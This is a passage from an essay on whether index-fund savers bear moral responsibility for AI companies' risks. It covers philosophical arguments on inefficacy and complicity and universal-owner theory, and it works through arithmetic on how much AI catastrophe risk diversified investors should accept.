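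Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why an equal share of a group's total effect doesn't measure what any one member's action achieves. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each is credited with an equal share, five lives, then none of them should leave to save one other person who would otherwise die. Yet if one of them did leave, the other four would still save all 25, and the extra person would survive too.

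Kagan arrives at a similar number by a better method. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but a customer who knows nothing about the other sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds. On average, buying one chicken therefore leads to one more chicken on a farm. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with a crate of *T* chickens the customer has a 1/*T* chance of causing an order for *T* more, and the two cancel.

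More precisely, the day's total determines whether one customer could have made a difference. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens, any one customer could have prevented the second order by staying at home, but if it sells 67, no single customer could have. Kagan also allows, as an exception, that a customer with reliable information that 66 other people will buy today can buy the 67th chicken without causing any harm.

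For shareholders, this means the 0.11 lives could be a saver's true expected effect, but only if the saver has no idea how close the other shareholders are to changing something.

### Buffers and thresholds

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that Kagan's exception is the normal case. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that sales have almost no chance of landing exactly on that threshold, so the expected effect of buying one T-shirt is far below one extra T-shirt printed.

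Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. Shops throw away or resell unsold meat, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mostly based on the land, feed and money they have, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle barely affects how many they raise. The buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He compares this to an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead, so a single vote has almost no chance of deciding the result.

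AI companies' profits can act as a buffer, like Richard's spare T-shirts. Suppose the $650 billion of expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, or roughly one expected death for every $8,000. On that average, a saver whose stake saved Nvidia $380 would cause about 0.05 expected deaths if Nvidia spent it all on AI. But Nvidia pays for its research out of profits, and another $380 wouldn't lead it to do more. Anthropic has a smaller buffer because it spends more than it earns and has to raise money from investors.

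A company can absorb most small changes without having a buffer in Budolfson's sense. Suppose it rounds the return it requires from new projects to the nearest half a percentage point. One saver's purchase would almost certainly leave the rounded figure unchanged, but there is a tiny chance that it would change the figure, with an effect far larger than the purchase alone could justify. If the saver doesn't know where the unrounded figure lies, the expected effect is about the same as it would be without rounding, as with the chickens. Only good evidence that the company is far from a threshold or wouldn't respond at all excuses the saver.

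The table applies both arguments to the 0.11 lives. It assumes that all shareholders vote once on a package of safety measures, that a majority of shares decides, and that passing the package cuts the risk by one percentage point. The saver controls the votes on $100,000 of shares. Where the saver has a forecast of the other votes, its error has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| What the saver knows about the other votes | Chance that the saver decides the result | Expected lives saved by voting yes |
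|---|---|---|
| Nothing: any level of support is equally likely | 1 in 700 million | 0.11 |
| Support should be about 48% | 1 in 95 million | 0.84 |
| Support should be about 10% | 1 in 7 billion trillion | Practically zero |
| About 10%, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the forecast is worthless | 1 in 700 billion | 0.0001 |

Averaging is right only in the first row. It understates what a saver can do in a close vote by a factor of seven, and overstates it enormously in a hopeless one. The last row corrects the third by allowing for a small doubt about the forecast, since no forecast of shareholders' behaviour warrants near-perfect confidence. That doubt accounts for nearly all of the remaining effect, which is comparable to a one-in-9,000 chance of saving a life and, though small, may still justify filling in a form.

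A saver's actual influence can be larger or smaller than this model implies. Boards sometimes change course after losing a third of the vote, so there may be several lower thresholds, which brings a saver's effect closer to the average. But the founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote everyone else, and index savers don't usually vote. They would have to persuade the fund manager, who might not notice until thousands of savers had made contact.

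Budolfson's argument also counts against some claims of complicity. If one purchase from a bad company has no expected effect on its revenue, the purchase doesn't support the company, though people often say it does. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, *C* would be practically zero.

But it would be strange for buffers to excuse investors. Budolfson points out that factory farmers could make each purchase harmless by deliberately breeding more animals and wasting them, which would only make the farmers' own conduct worse. Similarly, if buffers were an excuse, an AI company could make its investors innocent by saving so much cash that it no longer needed them, even though the company would be no safer and would be harder for anyone to restrain.

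### What savers do together

If each person's effect is close to zero, one option is to judge the group instead. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that worsens a thousand victims' pain by too little for anyone to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

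Other philosophers agree that the torturers act wrongly but reject Parfit's argument for why. Shrader-Frechette (1987) finds his arguments for harms too small to notice highly questionable. Kagan denies that the case is possible as described, because if the victim feels nothing at the start and agony at the end, at least one press of a button must have felt different from the one before. Parfit himself changed his mind in a draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he wrote that he had been mistaken and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

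Part of this puzzle doesn't arise for AI risk, because an increase in the chance of death can matter even if nobody feels it. But judging index savers as a group gives weaker grounds for condemning them than it does for the torturers. The pain would end if all the torturers stopped, whereas other investors would own the same companies if every index saver sold. By the previous section's estimates, even a very large boycott would probably stop only some AI projects. It is easier to criticise savers as a group for not using their power to influence the companies they own than for buying the shares.

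Julia Nefsky offers a reason to use that power that doesn't depend on changing the outcome. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) says that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *What Is the Point of Helping?* describes the assumption she rejects, that an act which makes no difference must be superfluous.

In her sense, an act helps, roughly, if it could be part of what brings about the outcome, and if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Suppose a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty men. Each man gets too little from any one pint to notice. Adding a pint still helps as long as the cart might arrive half empty, but not once it is certain to be full.

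Applied to AI, this test treats owning a fund differently from trying to influence its manager. Alphabet's AI projects are unlikely to fail because too few people bought index funds, so buying one hardly helps Alphabet build AI. Buying one helps a company that must keep raising money a little more. But an effort to make fund managers press for safety could easily fail because too few savers took part, so a letter to the manager helps even if it changes nothing by itself.

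It is reasonable to ask why this kind of help matters if the result would be the same without it. A saver who could spend the hour on something that certainly does good should probably do that instead. Nefsky's idea works best as a reason not to give up on an effort before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

Shareholders can have a duty to use their power even if they aren't complicit. *Shareholder theory and Kant's 'Duty of Beneficence'* (2013) concludes that shareholders must hold managers to account for what a company does to people who own no shares in it. Iris Marion Young, in her account of shared responsibility, also asks people to act without first finding them guilty.

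### Profiting from a wrong that someone else committed

A saver who contributes nothing to a wrong may still gain from it. Suppose a factory illegally diverts a river, ruining one farm but happening to irrigate another. The second farmer did nothing wrong, but is richer because of the crime. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that such a person can owe the victim compensation, because people who sincerely object to injustice should also object to its lasting effects, and keeping the proceeds is hard to reconcile with that objection. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry defended a similar duty in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), and argued that an innocent beneficiary should give up the gains even when returning them to their rightful owner is impossible.

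Smith applies this idea to shareholders. She would have people who profited from banks' wrongdoing before the financial crisis repay taxpayers for the bailouts, up to the amount they gained. Under that limit, a saver whose shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had doubled to $20,160 would owe at most $10,080. They would actually owe much less, since most of the companies' profits come from ordinary business.

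Critics object that the lucky farmer had no more control over the crime than a neighbour who became equally rich through good weather. If victims need help, taxing both farmers might be fairer than making one pay the whole amount. The lucky farmer may also have spent the money in good faith. Butt's supporters can reply that the lucky farmer gained from water diverted at a loss to the victim, whereas nobody lost anything through the neighbour's good weather.

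Shares make it especially hard to trace who gained. Someone who bought an index fund last month paid a price that already included the profits investors expected from AI, so most of the gain so far went to earlier owners who have sold. Traders can also use options to profit from a rise in Nvidia's price without owning a share or having any legal link to the company. If financial gain alone creates a duty, these traders have that duty too.

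AI risk raises a further problem, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and there is no victim to compensate yet. If the worst happened, there might be nobody left to pay or be paid. Any payment would have to come earlier, such as giving some of the gains to people working to reduce the danger, but it is unclear whether savers owe this as compensation. Suppose a taxi driver speeds through a town, putting pedestrians at risk and getting the passenger home sooner. If nobody is hurt, the driver has still done wrong, but it is hard to say what the passenger owes the pedestrians. A passenger who notices the speeding should tell the driver to slow down.

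Savers are also among the people in danger, so they may not have gained overall. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of being killed costs each person at least $100,000, about ten times the gain of the saver whose AI shares doubled. That saver is a victim of the companies as well as an owner. But people who own no shares run the same risk for no return, so if a saver owes part of the gain to anyone, it is to them.

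## Why would an owner of the whole market want to restrain one company?

The saver's reasons to restrain an AI company have so far been moral, and universal-owner theory adds a financial one. Suppose a factory saves $10 million by dumping waste in a river, and the waste costs farms and fisheries downstream $15 million. An investor who owns only the factory gains from the dumping, but one who owns the same fraction of the factory, the farms and the fisheries loses money and would rather the factory treated its waste. The damage downstream is an externality, a cost or benefit to others that does not appear in the accounts of the company that caused it.

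According to Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), the term "universal owner" entered corporate governance debates in the 1990s. Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American shareholder activists, were thinking of large pension funds. They wrote in 1996 that a pension fund could care about pollution, vocational education and retraining. The owner of a single company would see these as costs that the company's rivals didn't bear. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams sketched an agenda in which universal owners would increasingly help shape public policy.

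Later writers mostly applied the idea to climate change. A 2011 UN-backed report, quoted in Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), concluded that universal owners had a financial interest in reducing the environmental damage their companies do. Ellen Quigley, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019) that these owners can't escape climate change by rearranging their portfolios, so they should try to cut emissions in the economy itself. Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) estimated what such a policy would be worth to BlackRock's clients. Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, defends a narrower version of the theory.

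### When owners and society disagree

Suppose a company is considering a project that would add *G* to its own value, reduce the value of the other companies in a universal owner's portfolio by *L*, and impose costs of *H* on people and assets outside the portfolio. An investor who owns only that company approves if *G* is above zero. The universal owner approves if *G* is greater than *L*. The project is good for society only if *G* is greater than *L* + *H*. The table gives figures for four invented projects, in billions of dollars.

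| Project | *G* | *L* | *H* | Owner of one company | Universal owner | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new warehouse | 10 | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A factory process that harms people's health | 10 | 4 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risky lending by a large bank | 10 | 15 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| A price cut that takes sales from rivals | 2 | 5 | −10 | Yes | No | Yes |

A universal owner can want too little restraint or too much. It stops the risky lending but allows the factory process, because most of the harm from that process falls on people's health and not on other companies. In the last row, *H* is negative because customers gain $10 billion, but the universal owner still opposes the price cut because it also owns the rivals. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, cite evidence that airline tickets may have cost more because the same diversified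 investors owned competing airlines.

The size of the owner's stake doesn't affect these answers. Someone who owns a fraction *s* of every company gains *sG* and loses *sL*, and *sG* is greater than *sL* exactly when *G* is greater than *L*. An investor with 8% of the market would gain $0.8 billion from the bank's lending and lose $1.2 billion. A saver with $100,000 in a $70 trillion market would gain about $14 and lose $21, so both owners are better off if the bank stops.

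The stake cancels out only if the investor owns the same fraction of every company, as an index fund roughly does. Someone who owns a fraction *a* of the company and *b* of the others approves a project when *aG* is greater than *bL*. For a founder with nearly all their wealth in one company, *b* is close to zero, so they would approve almost any profitable project.

The size of an investor's holding also matters when restraining the company costs money. The investor with 8% of the market would save $400 million by stopping the lending and could easily justify a $20 million campaign, whereas the saver would save only $7.

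### Condon's oil companies

Condon's example is a real-world version of the risky lending. If BlackRock forced ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fell by a fifth, its holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, Condon ran a standard model of the climate and the economy twice, once with emissions on their usual path and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year until 2100. The avoided damage to BlackRock's portfolio came to $9.7 billion in today's money, so BlackRock's clients would be $3.4 billion better off. Condon calls this an oversimplification.

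The weakest assumption behind the estimated $3.4 billion gain for BlackRock's clients is that other producers wouldn't replace the lost oil. Kahan and Rock calculate that the gain disappears if competitors' responses offset more than 35% of the benefit. They cite a study that put the replacement of lost production at around 50%, which would turn the gain into a loss of about $1.5 billion. Many of the competitors are beyond BlackRock's influence, including state companies such as Saudi Aramco and about 9,000 independent American producers. A universal owner has a better case for changes that competitors wouldn't offset by producing more, such as making an oil company's operations more efficient.

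The result also depends on how much investors care about the distant future. Tallarita imagines an index fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could spend money in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. If the fund discounted the future at 2% a year, within the range that most experts recommend for climate damage, it would spend up to $809 million. At 7%, which is closer to what investors expect from shares, it would spend less than $2 million. Condon's $9.7 billion figure already uses a 7% rate, but at that rate investors would give very little weight to a danger more than a century away.

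Tallarita adds that index funds have too little financial exposure to the regions where climate change will do the most harm. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. In the model's terms, much of the damage there is *H*, which a universal owner has no financial reason to count.

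### Gordon's narrower claim

Gordon rejects the idea that universal owners will absorb all externalities. He argues that the people invested in the funds have interests besides their portfolios, a wealthy minority owns most shares, much of the economy is private, and governments won't hand their power to asset managers. He bases his own argument on systematic risk, which investors cannot diversify away because it affects the whole market.

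An index fund gains little if Burger King is run better, because Burger King will mostly take customers from McDonald's, which the fund also owns. But the fund can't diversify away a financial crisis. Investors dislike risk, so they may accept a slightly lower average return to make a crisis less likely. Suppose shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 18%. If a safety measure lowered the return by 0.1 points but reduced the standard deviation to 17%, an investor could borrow a little to buy more shares and bring the risk back up to 18%. That investor would then earn 4.13 points above safe assets instead of 4, ignoring the cost of borrowing above the safe rate.

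Gordon's argument covers different cases from the wider theory. The polluted river is an externality, but it does not endanger the whole market, so his argument gives an index fund no reason to clean it up. However, his argument can support a safety measure that lowers the portfolio's average return. The test of *G* against *L* would reject that measure if both were simple averages. Gordon notes that Condon's oil example is strictly about raising average returns, not reducing systematic risk.

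Gordon's version also avoids the problem with the price cut. A crash damages portfolios by damaging the real economy, so preventing one helps workers and customers too. The main risks he identifies are climate change and financial instability and, more tentatively, social unrest. For example, if an activist investor wanted a very large bank to take more risk, an index fund should vote against the activist, because the bank's failure could damage the fund's other companies, as Lehman Brothers' failure did in 2008.

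### How little of the gain reaches the manager

The manager pays for any campaign, but nearly all of the gain goes to its clients. Suppose a manager holds 8% of the market for its clients and charges them 0.05% a year. It spends $20 million persuading a company to drop a harmful project, and the market's total value rises by $10 billion. The clients gain $800 million, 40 times the cost of the campaign. The manager's fees rise by $400,000 a year, which is 0.05% of the clients' gain. Even if the extra fees continued forever, they would be worth only $4 million today at a discount rate of 10%, so the campaign would leave the manager $16 million worse off.

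Competition further weakens an index fund manager's incentive to pay for a campaign to influence a company. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst explained why in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). If the campaign raises the value of the fund's holdings, a rival fund that tracks the same index gets the same rise without spending anything. The manager that paid can't advertise better returns, and if it raises its fee to recover the cost, clients can move to the rival. Bebchuk and Hirst concluded that index fund managers have reason to defer too much to company executives and to spend too little on stewardship, which is shareholders' use of votes, meetings and public statements to influence companies.

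A manager can even earn more in fees from a decision that leaves its clients as a group worse off, because managers charge more for specialised funds. Suppose the $800 million gain for index clients came with a $200 million loss in the same manager's energy fund, which charges 0.4%. The clients as a group would be $600 million better off, but the manager would gain $400,000 a year in fees from the index funds and lose $800,000 a year from the energy fund.

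Kahan and Rock nevertheless think large managers have much stronger reasons to limit externalities than shareholders who own only the company causing them. Gordon suggests a manager could attract clients by advertising its work on systematic risk. To keep costs low, he also advises index funds to respond to other shareholders' proposals instead of starting their own campaigns. The manager has to decide how to vote anyway, so an extra $400,000 may be enough to influence its vote even if it would never justify a campaign.

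The theory fits pension funds better than asset managers, as Monks and Minow assumed, because a pension fund's members keep the whole gain on their holdings. But a fund that owns 0.5% of the market would receive only $50 million of the $10 billion and would still pay the full cost of its campaign.

### Whose interests must directors and managers serve?

Even a manager who wanted to protect the whole portfolio would have to persuade directors whose duty is to one company. Meta shareholder James McRitchie sued to challenge this. Institutional investors, most of them diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, so he argued that its directors should run the company for the good of diversified shareholders, which would mean considering the whole economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case for Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruling that directors owe their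 duties to shareholders as investors in that company. A company can write a different duty into its charter, but Meta's other shareholders couldn't do this without Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the vote with only 13.6% of the equity.

*When Fiduciaries Collide* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) points out that a board that refuses to reduce its company's externalities and a pension trustee who tries to vote that board out over them can both be doing their duty.

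Gordon accepts that courts can't force a board to protect shareholders' other investments, but he argues in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that a board may choose to do so, because courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. Gordon (2023), in a reply to Kahan and Rock also called *Systematic Stewardship*, points out that boards already favour some shareholders' outside interests. In a 1971 case, Sinclair Oil had made a subsidiary pay such large dividends that the subsidiary couldn't pursue new oil projects. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed this because the other shareholders received the same dividend per share. Gordon suggests that if boards can accommodate a controlling owner, they can accommodate diversified owners too. He thinks the real test is whether shareholders re-elect the directors.

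Kahan and Rock reply that the legal risk grows as the plan becomes more ambitious. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street openly worked together to elect boards that would carry out Condon's plan, other shareholders could sue the directors for disloyalty and the three fund managers for helping them. An agreement to cut output across an industry could also break antitrust law, whatever its purpose. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the three firms on similar grounds, alleging that they had used their shares to reduce coal production.

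The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kahan and Rock concede that a board runs little risk if it can justify lower emissions as good for the company in the long run. The dispute is about boards that openly sacrifice their own company's value, and the Meta ruling makes doing so look riskier than Gordon suggests.

The manager's duties to its own clients create a further conflict. BlackRock owes investors in its energy fund the same loyalty as its index clients. ExxonMobil and Chevron made up 39% of that $2 billion fund when Kahan and Rock wrote, so Condon's plan would have cost its investors about 8% of their money. The problem extends beyond energy funds. Among the index funds run by the three big managers, Tallarita examined the 20 with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil and estimated that many would lose from a measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole.

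A manager could vote each fund's shares separately. Kahan and Rock object that this reduces the manager's voting power, but the loss may be small. For example, BlackRock's energy fund held roughly $450 million of ExxonMobil, probably no more than 4% of the ExxonMobil shares that BlackRock managed. The loss would be larger if many of the funds Tallarita discusses also voted separately.

Condon notes that pension funds that pay all members from a single pool avoid this conflict, since the members all own the same mix of investments. But members near retirement may care less than younger ones about a distant danger. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *State Attorneys General Must Correct Investor Fiduciary Duty Guidance* (2026) argues that trustees must balance the two groups fairly and may not unreasonably put short-term returns ahead of long-term risks.

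### What happened when investors tried this on climate change

Diversified investors have pressed oil companies hard enough to suggest that they care about more than each company's profits. In 2017, shareholders of fossil fuel and utility companies voted on 18 proposals for an analysis of how their company would fare if governments limited global warming to two degrees. Average support was 41%, and three proposals passed. A year later, investors withdrew 12 of 20 similar proposals because the boards had given in. Condon thinks the portfolio theory explains this, because index funds gain little from better information about one company but still backed such proposals. Shareholders with concentrated holdings supported climate proposals less, which also fits the theory.

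But publishing an analysis costs an oil company very little. The theory makes a distinctive prediction only when a company must give up profit to benefit others, and Kahan and Rock found no campaign that had openly asked for this. José Azar and colleagues found in 2021 that companies in which the three big managers owned more shares tended to have lower carbon emissions afterwards. Gordon cites their study as evidence that engagement works, but the finding is a correlation, and a company can reduce its own emissions by selling an oil field to someone who keeps pumping.

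The best-known test is the 2021 contest for ExxonMobil's board. Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, nominated four directors and criticised the company's approach to climate change. ExxonMobil was vulnerable because its shareholders had lost 17.5% over five years, a return 45 percentage points below that of its peers. Three of the four nominees won seats. BlackRock voted for three of the nominees, and Vanguard and State Street voted for two each. Together the three managers cast almost 20% of the possible votes.

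It is hard to tell whether the investors who backed Engine No. 1 did so to protect their other holdings. Engine No. 1 argued that its plan would make ExxonMobil itself more valuable, and the share price barely moved when the results came out, so investors apparently didn't expect the outcome to lower ExxonMobil's value. Kahan and Rock found that, among the 30 largest shareholders, those who backed management tended to have more of their money in ExxonMobil, as the theory would predict. But only four backed management, and three of them (Geode, Northern Trust and Norges Bank, which runs Norway's wealth fund) held ExxonMobil at close to its market weight, which made them universal owners too.

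ExxonMobil's later decisions don't look like those of a company restrained for the sake of the wider market. In January 2022 it said it aimed to eliminate net emissions from its own operations by 2050, but this excluded the much larger emissions from burning the fuel it sells. In October 2023, with Engine No. 1's nominees still on the board, it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Three months later it sued two investors who had proposed faster emissions cuts. CalPERS, the Californian pension fund, opposed the entire board over the lawsuit in May 2024, but shareholders re-elected every director.

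Investors had tried to work together through Climate Action 100+, an alliance that grew from 360 members in 2019 to about 700. Miazad defends it as a way to help companies comply with a growing body of climate regulation. In 2023 the alliance shifted its emphasis from disclosure to emissions cuts. State Street left in February 2024, and BlackRock, citing legal concerns in the US, moved its membership to its international arm. Both managers had been willing to ask companies for information, but they reduced their involvement when the requests could cost companies money.

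## Does universal-owner theory give a reason to limit AI risk?

An AI catastrophe fits universal-owner theory better than climate change does. Diversifying can't protect investors from a disaster that destroys the whole economy, so such a disaster is a clear case of the systematic risk that Gordon thinks index funds should try to reduce. Two of Tallarita's objections to the climate argument are also weaker for AI. First, many people in the industry expect very powerful AI within years. At a 7% discount rate, a loss ten years away still counts for about half its size, while a loss in 2150 counts for almost nothing. Second, a disaster on this scale would reach the rich countries where index funds keep most of their money.

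For an index fund investor, one company's gain is small compared with the loss of every company. Suppose a project would raise Nvidia's value by 10% but add one percentage point to the chance that every company becomes worthless. Someone who owns only Nvidia would gain about 9% on average. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would gain $759 from Nvidia but lose about $1,000 on average from the extra risk, and so should want Nvidia to drop the project.

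One advocate of universal ownership guessed that there is a 20% chance that companies develop human-level AI in the coming decades, a 50% chance that such an AI would have the wrong goals, and a 50% chance that shareholders would then lose everything. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 5% of the portfolio. If AI companies make up a fifth of the portfolio, its owners could accept a 25% fall in the value of those companies to avoid the danger. They could, for example, have the companies move engineers from new products to safety research.

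The advocate called these figures quick and unchecked. The 25% is the largest fall that owners should accept to remove the risk completely, so a safety measure that removed a tenth of the risk would justify a fall of only 2.5%. A sympathetic reader hoped that shared owners could coordinate patient and safe AI development among companies and governments, but doubted that investors had much influence in China. The advocate also said the plan could backfire, because investors who learn how powerful AI could become might press companies to build it sooner.

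### How much risk would a universal owner accept?

Suppose a portfolio is worth 1 today and stays at 1 if AI companies hold back. If they press ahead and succeed, its value rises to 1 + *g*. If they cause a catastrophe, which has probability *p*, it falls to zero. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the average result, wants the companies to press ahead when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1, which means *p* < *g*/(1 + *g*).

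If success would raise the portfolio's value by 50%, this owner accepts any risk of catastrophe below 33%.

Most investors are more cautious than that. Economists often represent caution with logarithmic utility, which treats a doubling of wealth as just good enough to balance an equal chance of halving it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an owner with this attitude would refuse even a tiny risk of losing everything. If a catastrophe instead leaves a fraction *f* of the portfolio, the owner wants the companies to press ahead when

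(1 − *p*) ln(1 + *g*) + *p* ln *f* > 0, which means *p* < ln(1 + *g*)/(ln(1 + *g*) − ln *f*).

If the portfolio gains 50% without a catastrophe and keeps a tenth of its value after one, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is about 15%. The table gives this limit for other gains and losses.

| Gain if AI succeeds | Risk-neutral owner, nothing left | Logarithmic utility, 10% left | Logarithmic utility, 1% left |
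|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 200% | 67% | 32% | 19% |
| 900% | 90% | 50% | 33% |

In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, every owner in the table who expects a gain of 50% or more would tell the companies to go ahead.

But investors more often have to decide whether to back a safety measure than make the rare choice between AI and no AI. For safety measures, the same arithmetic justifies much more caution. Suppose a risk-neutral owner has $100 invested, with a 90% chance of gaining 50% and a 10% chance of losing everything. The average result is $135. Cutting the risk to 9% raises it to $136.50, so the owner should pay up to $1.50, or 1.5% of the portfolio, for that reduction. The owner with logarithmic utility, who would keep a tenth after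 a catastrophe, should pay up to about 2.7%.

If Nvidia alone could deliver the one-point cut, a risk-neutral universal owner should accept a fall of nearly 20% in Nvidia's value to get it, because Nvidia is only 7.59% of the index. An investor who held only Nvidia should accept a fall of only 1.5%. Both would lose everything in a catastrophe, but the universal owner has 13 times as much to protect for each dollar of Nvidia stock.

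Waiting can also be worth the cost. At a 7% discount rate, receiving the 50% gain a year late costs the owner of $100 about $3.30 if AI succeeds. A year's delay is worth that much if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. So a universal owner has little financial reason to stop AI development, but may have a strong one to pay to make it safer or slower.

### What the portfolio leaves out

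Restraining AI companies is expensive for index investors because those companies make up so much of the index. If lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $1.50 per $100 invested, a measure that cut the value of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta by a fifth, costing an S&P 500 fund 4% of its value, would have to lower the risk by about 2.7 points to be worth it. If all 41 companies that Bianco counts as AI-related fell by a fifth, the fund would lose nearly 10%, and the measure would have to lower the risk by 6.5 points. As AI companies make up more of the index, a universal owner's interests become more like those of someone who owns only AI companies.

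The other companies in the index may also profit from AI in ways that do not make society richer. Suppose that of every $100 companies receive, $60 goes to wages and $10 is profit. If AI lets them move $5 from wages to profit, their profits rise by 50% without the economy producing any more. If share prices rise in proportion, a risk-neutral universal owner would accept up to a 33% risk of catastrophe for that gain.

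Most savers are also workers, so a fund manager who looks only at savers' portfolios can misjudge their interests. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in an index fund would make a one-time gain of $50,000 if share prices rose 50%. If they also lost their job to AI, one year without pay would cost them more than they had gained.

People who own no shares matter to a universal owner only as workers and customers. In the model of *G*, *L* and *H*, most of the harm to them is part of *H*, which the owner ignores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not. The images don't noticeably reduce other companies' profits either, so a universal owner has no more reason than anyone else to stop them.

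Share prices can recover quickly even after mass death. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, yet the market recovered from its initial crash within months. An engineered virus that mainly killed retired people might do little lasting damage to company profits.

A universal owner also can't lose more than its portfolio. If a government seized every share without hurting anyone, the owner would lose as much as in a catastrophe that killed everyone. The theory therefore gives the owner equally strong reasons to prevent both, which is a serious flaw in a guide to preventing extinction.

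The largest loss that a portfolio leaves out is the owners' own lives. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of being killed is worth at least $100,000 to each person, at the value US regulators put on a life. For a saver with $100,000 in an index fund, protecting the portfolio from the same risk is worth only about $1,500. A manager who considers only the portfolio therefore leaves out more than 98% of what this saver stands to lose.

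Counting lives does not always lead to more caution, since AI might also save them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) describes Jones's earlier work on an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% chance. (The match with the risk-neutral limit above is a coincidence.) People somewhat more averse to risk would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption means little to someone already rich. But if the AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the more cautious group would accept about 25%.

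### What would society pay?

Jones's newer work asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk, given that companies will build the technology anyway. Jones leaves future generations out of the main calculation, so the answer depends only on what people alive today would pay to protect themselves. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With values Jones considers low (*η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *V* = 180), the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

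In a fuller version, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over a decade and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. On these assumptions, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

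These recommendations look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, with GDP at $85,000 per person. Jones's formula implies that this would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to compare the value of a whole remaining life with the cost of one year's spending instead of ten, and the simulations have the same problem. Spending is easier to justify if the risk is higher. At 5%, the first dollars spent would bring benefits worth about twice their cost.

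Even with the correction, a universal owner who counts only share values will want to spend a small fraction of what society should spend to limit AI risk.

### Do share prices already reflect the danger?

If share prices reflected the risk of an AI catastrophe, a company that made AI safer would immediately raise the value of the whole market. Investors could then collect the benefit, so a pension fund would not have to ask a 63-year-old member to give up returns for a benefit that mostly goes to a 27-year-old.

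In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether investors demand extra returns for bearing various AI risks. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI and risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted their topics into categories of harm, and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected news in each category. If investors worry about a category, the shares most exposed to it should earn different returns from the shares least exposed.

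Only news in the misinformation category had a reliable effect. Buying the shares most exposed to it and selling the least exposed earned an extra 0.49 to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But the category's name is misleading, because the peaks in this news came mostly from AI policy events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen concludes that investors were probably reacting to how clear the rules on AI were. The category is based on a single topic, which also contributed to the categories for misuse and for social and environmental harm.

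Shen's results provide almost no evidence about catastrophe. Shen could not test the category for AI safety and system failures because no news topic matched it closely enough to produce a measure. This kind of test would have trouble detecting extinction risk anyway, because it compares shares more exposed to a danger with shares less exposed to it, and extinction would make all of them worthless. Investors also have no reason to pay extra for a share that would hold its value after extinction, because nobody would be alive to sell it.

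### Why companies overlook a danger they share

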